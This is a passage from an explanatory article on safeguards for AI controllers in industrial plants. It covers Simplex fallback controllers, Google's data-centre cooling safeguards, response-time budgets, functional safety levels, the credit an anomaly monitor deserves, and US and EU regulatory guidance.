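where P is a table of weights, chosen so that V always decreases while the trusted controller is running. They then find a value c such that every state with V(x) ≤ c respects all the plant's limits. From any of these states, the trusted controller brings the process back without breaking a limit. The software has to switch before the AI can push the state outside this region.

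Simplex requires no explanation of the AI and no learned model of normal behaviour. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the rule, and both stay the same when a supplier updates the AI. An anomaly detector can still be useful for triggering an earlier switch, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

The guarantee depends on correct readings, so a slipped level sensor defeats it. It also depends on hardware, because a single crash can stop the AI, the PID loop and the switching rule if they share one computer. It also requires a trusted controller. Yokkaichi had none, so the fallback was an operator. A switch to a person has to come earlier than a switch to a machine, because the person needs time to take in the situation. The trusted controller does not have to be as efficient as the AI. A simple program that reduces the feed and brings the column to a safe standstill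 might be enough.

### The safeguards on Google's cooling

*Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018) describes an early industrial example, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind that directly controlled the cooling of several data centres. Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would save the most energy within the operators' safety limits.

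Google listed eight safeguards. The AI estimated its uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions. The cloud software checked each remaining action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again before carrying it out. Continuous monitoring looked for breaches of the limits. A breach triggered an automatic failover to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid jolting the equipment. Conventional rules served as a backup, the cloud and the site stayed in constant communication, and operators could override the AI at any time.

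None of the eight safeguards explains the AI's decisions. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. It reported savings of about 30% on average, up from 12% when the system started. Google didn't publish how often the failover acted or how often it acted needlessly, so readers can't judge how well the safeguards worked.

Later deployments saved less energy but used similar methods. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial facilities. Yokogawa's more recent controllers, at Yokkaichi and, since 2025, at the Fadhili gas plant, run more hazardous processes. Yokkaichi had the same kind of safeguards as Google.

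### How long does an operator have?

Process safety time is the time from the start of a failure to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. For the frozen AI it is 80 minutes, and detection, diagnosis and action must all fit within that time. Suppose the operator needs 15 minutes to rule out a faulty sensor and find the cause. The frozen software no longer accepts commands from the screen, so someone needs another 10 minutes to reach the pump and slow it by hand.

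| Source of the warning | Detection | Diagnosis | Action | Time left before overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of demand forecast errors | 6 min | 15 min | 10 min | 49 min |
| High alarm at 2.5 m | 30 min | 15 min | 10 min | 25 min |
| A detector that needs ten readings | 60 min | 15 min | 10 min | None; 5 min too late |

The last row uses the ten-reading delay of the CUSUM chart that found the leaking valve. That delay was excellent for such a small leak, but it would be too long here.

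A common rule of thumb in process safety is to complete the whole response within half of the process safety time, which gives a limit of 40 minutes here. A response triggered by the forecast chart takes 31 minutes and meets this limit, but one triggered by the high alarm takes 55 minutes and doesn't. The response also has to be quick enough for the fastest credible failure. If the pump froze at 100% while the town used almost no water, the level would rise by 3.3 cm a minute and the tank would overflow after 24 minutes. The waterworks needs an automatic response for that case, because the operator would take 25 minutes even if detection were instant.

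Some processes move too fast for a person to intervene. When a generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid at full load, steam keeps driving the turbine, but the electrical load no longer resists it. A turbine that takes ten seconds to go from standstill to normal speed under full torque gains another 10% in about one second. It then needs to trip, because overspeed can tear the rotor apart. The SWaT detector that Koistinen and colleagues built used ten-second averages, and Dutta's software took about 16 seconds to write an explanation. Both are too slow, so only fast, automatic protection can stop the turbine in time.

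Slower monitoring can still help with the same turbine. If a steam valve closes slightly more slowly each month, there are months in which to detect the change, and a mechanic can free the valve before it has to shut fast. A learned detector is therefore better suited to finding weakened protection than to providing it. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, which matters most when the AI takes part in control.

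### How functional safety counts protection

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that prevents accidents. Its basic measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the equipment doesn't work when needed. The inverse is the risk reduction factor. A pump trip that fails once in 100 demands has a PFD of 0.01 and makes overflows 100 times rarer.

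For a single device whose hidden faults only a test can reveal, a simple approximation is

average PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults and T is the time between tests. A hidden fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one such fault every 50 years and a test every year, the PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts protective functions into safety integrity levels (SIL). IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants.

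| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands assume no more than about one demand on the protection per year. If an AI creates a demand every week, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

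A monitor not built to these standards is normally part of the ordinary control system, for which IEC 61511 sets three restrictions. Engineers may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protective layer in that system. The layer must be sufficiently independent of the cause of the problem, and if the control system is the cause, engineers may claim only one such layer. They also may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

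That last restriction limits how far a good record can justify relying on an AI. Four years without trouble, as at Yokkaichi, show with 95% confidence only that failures happen less than about once every 16 months. Even after decades of good operation, an engineer would have to assume one dangerous failure every 11 years.

Suppose an AI fills a tank with a dangerous liquid, and the owner will accept one overflow in 10,000 years. If the control system fails dangerously once every 11 years, the protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of about 900, which requires a SIL 2 trip. If the owner claims a factor of 10 for a monitor, the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of only 90, and a cheaper SIL 1 design is enough. But if the monitor catches only half of the dangerous failures, the tank will overflow about once in 2,000 years, five times as often as the owner intended, and nobody would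 notice the error from the plant's operating record.

### What the standards say about AI

The standards offer little support for using AI inside the protection. The software part of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) marks using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), classifies uses of AI in more detail, by how close they are to the safety function. An AI may make decisions within the function, support it with diagnostics, help engineers develop it, influence it indirectly, or be separated well enough that the AI can't affect the function. If a separate trip protected the tank, the tank's AI would indirectly influence the safety function, because a bad AI would make the trip act more often. A neural network that decided by itself when to stop the pump would be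 inside the safety function.

The report also divides AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for Class II, but additional methods, such as extra testing or supervision by a simpler system, can make up for what they lack. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. A small decision tree might fall into Class I, while a deep network would need a strong case even for Class II.

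TR 5469 is a technical report. It contains guidance but no requirements, so a supplier can't truthfully claim that a product conforms to it. Its intended successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is planned in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. If a brochure cites either document, the buyer should ask which edition the supplier used and who did the assessment.

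### No credit or limited credit?

The first argument for giving an anomaly detector no credit for risk reduction is its test results. To be credited with a factor of 10, a monitor must miss no more than one dangerous event in ten. With the conformal threshold, Koistinen and colleagues' detector caught 20 of 41 attacks on SWaT, a factor of just under 2. With network data added, it caught 26, a factor of about 2.7. These were attacks on a conventionally controlled plant, and no comparable figure exists for an AI's bad decisions.

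A good score also might not last. A PFD has to remain valid until the next test, but the same researchers found that a detector recalibrated after two years no longer caught attacks effectively. If an alarm depends on an operator, the operator's failures count too. If a detector catches 90% of events and an operator responds correctly to 90% of alarms, together they stop only 81% of events, which reduces risk by a factor of about 5. A monitor that shares a sensor with the AI adds no protection when that sensor is wrong.

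Defenders of limited credit can point out that plants already count on uncertified protection. IEC 61511 permits the factor of 10 because ordinary alarms and interlocks prevent accidents, and a water balance calculated in a separate PLC is no worse than many of them. If owners got no credit for good monitors, they would have less reason to install them.

Testing can settle part of the disagreement. If a monitor catches every one of n realistic test faults, an owner can be 95% confident that it misses no more than a tenth of such faults when

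0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 29 faults without a miss. A factor of 100 would require 299. For a simple limit, an engineer can inject such faults in a day and repeat the test every year. For a learned detector, the tests show little about kinds of faults that nobody thought to include, and each retraining calls for a new round.

A fixed limit or a physical balance therefore seems to deserve limited credit, provided that it has its own sensor and computer, acts automatically or well within the time budget, and passes regular tests. A learned detector should get no credit until someone can show a comparable result for the failures in question. It still benefits the plant, because faults that engineers repair early never place a demand on the trip. An explanation should get no credit because it neither detects nor changes a dangerous state.

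### What US agencies ask for

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements, but they don't suggest any values. For the tank, an owner might switch to PID when the level reading is more than ten minutes old, when the demand forecast is off by more than 30 m³ per hour for two readings in a row, or when the clamp has cut three orders in one night.

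The agencies also want owners to add the AI's failure states, and ways of bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. Contracts should specify when the operator can disable AI features, and should require suppliers to tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A fallback that only the supplier can activate won't help if the supplier can't be reached when it is needed. The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety.

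NIST has started work on more specific advice. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note of 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce a critical infrastructure profile, a version of NIST's voluntary AI risk framework adapted to that sector. They list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. One of their examples, robots with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, is close to a Simplex arrangement. Others include optimisation systems that degrade gracefully while alerting supervisors, and plant monitors that are themselves monitored for changes outside their verified range.

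The note sets no requirements and doesn't define how much explainability is enough. NIST invites operators and suppliers to contribute through its *Concept Note* page, where they can join a community of interest. No draft profile appears to have followed. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed only the concept note, and its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September, didn't mention a draft. In September, NIST did publish a draft of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), but this is a revision of its general security guide. Comments on it are due by 30 November.

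### Which plant AI does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the American guidance. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI meant as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the networks that deliver electricity, heat, gas and water.

Three articles deal most directly with oversight. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override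 it, and stop it in a safe state, which for the tank means having a working fallback.

Users of high-risk systems generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum would be too short to reveal the gradual change described earlier, in which each weekly update made the AI fill the tank 1 cm higher. After 50 weeks, even the oldest remaining log would show a raised level, which would therefore look normal.

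The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret "safety component" narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the AI has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. The organisation using it also has to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same product could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another. The draft gives these examples, among others:

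| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for monitoring water pressure | Yes |
| Anomaly detection in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures | Yes |
| Demand forecasts to optimise a grid, with core safety functions handled separately | No |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline, with independent safety systems in operation | No |
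| Cybersecurity monitoring of a grid's networks | No |

On this reading, the tank's AI controller would probably fall outside the high-risk category because its purpose is to save electricity. An AI detector that monitors the level to prevent an overflow would probably fall inside it if the waterworks is a critical entity. The draft sensibly rewards owners who keep their safety systems independent, but in this case the detector would need logs, transparency and human oversight under the Act, while the riskier controller would not. A supplier could also take much the same detector out of the category by describing it as a cybersecurity product.

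The European Commission may still change this. Its consultation ran until 23 June 2026, and it doesn't appear to have published a final version since. It also notes that the examples aren't exhaustive and that it may update them.

The duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay, which were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The new date applies whether or not the standards are ready.

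Systems in use before that date stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly. According to McCann FitzGerald, those used by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that could matter to a municipal waterworks. For other owners, whether the Act applies may depend largely on whether retraining an AI counts as a significant design change.

The Act also contains a right to explanation, but it doesn't cover these systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The article excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, which are the safety components of critical infrastructure, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. A resident whose cellar floods can't use Article 86 to find out why an AI kept the pump running.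 Even without the exclusion, the operator couldn't use it, because the right belongs to the people affected by a decision. An operator who wants explanations has to rely on the transparency duties, where they apply, or on the contract with the supplier.
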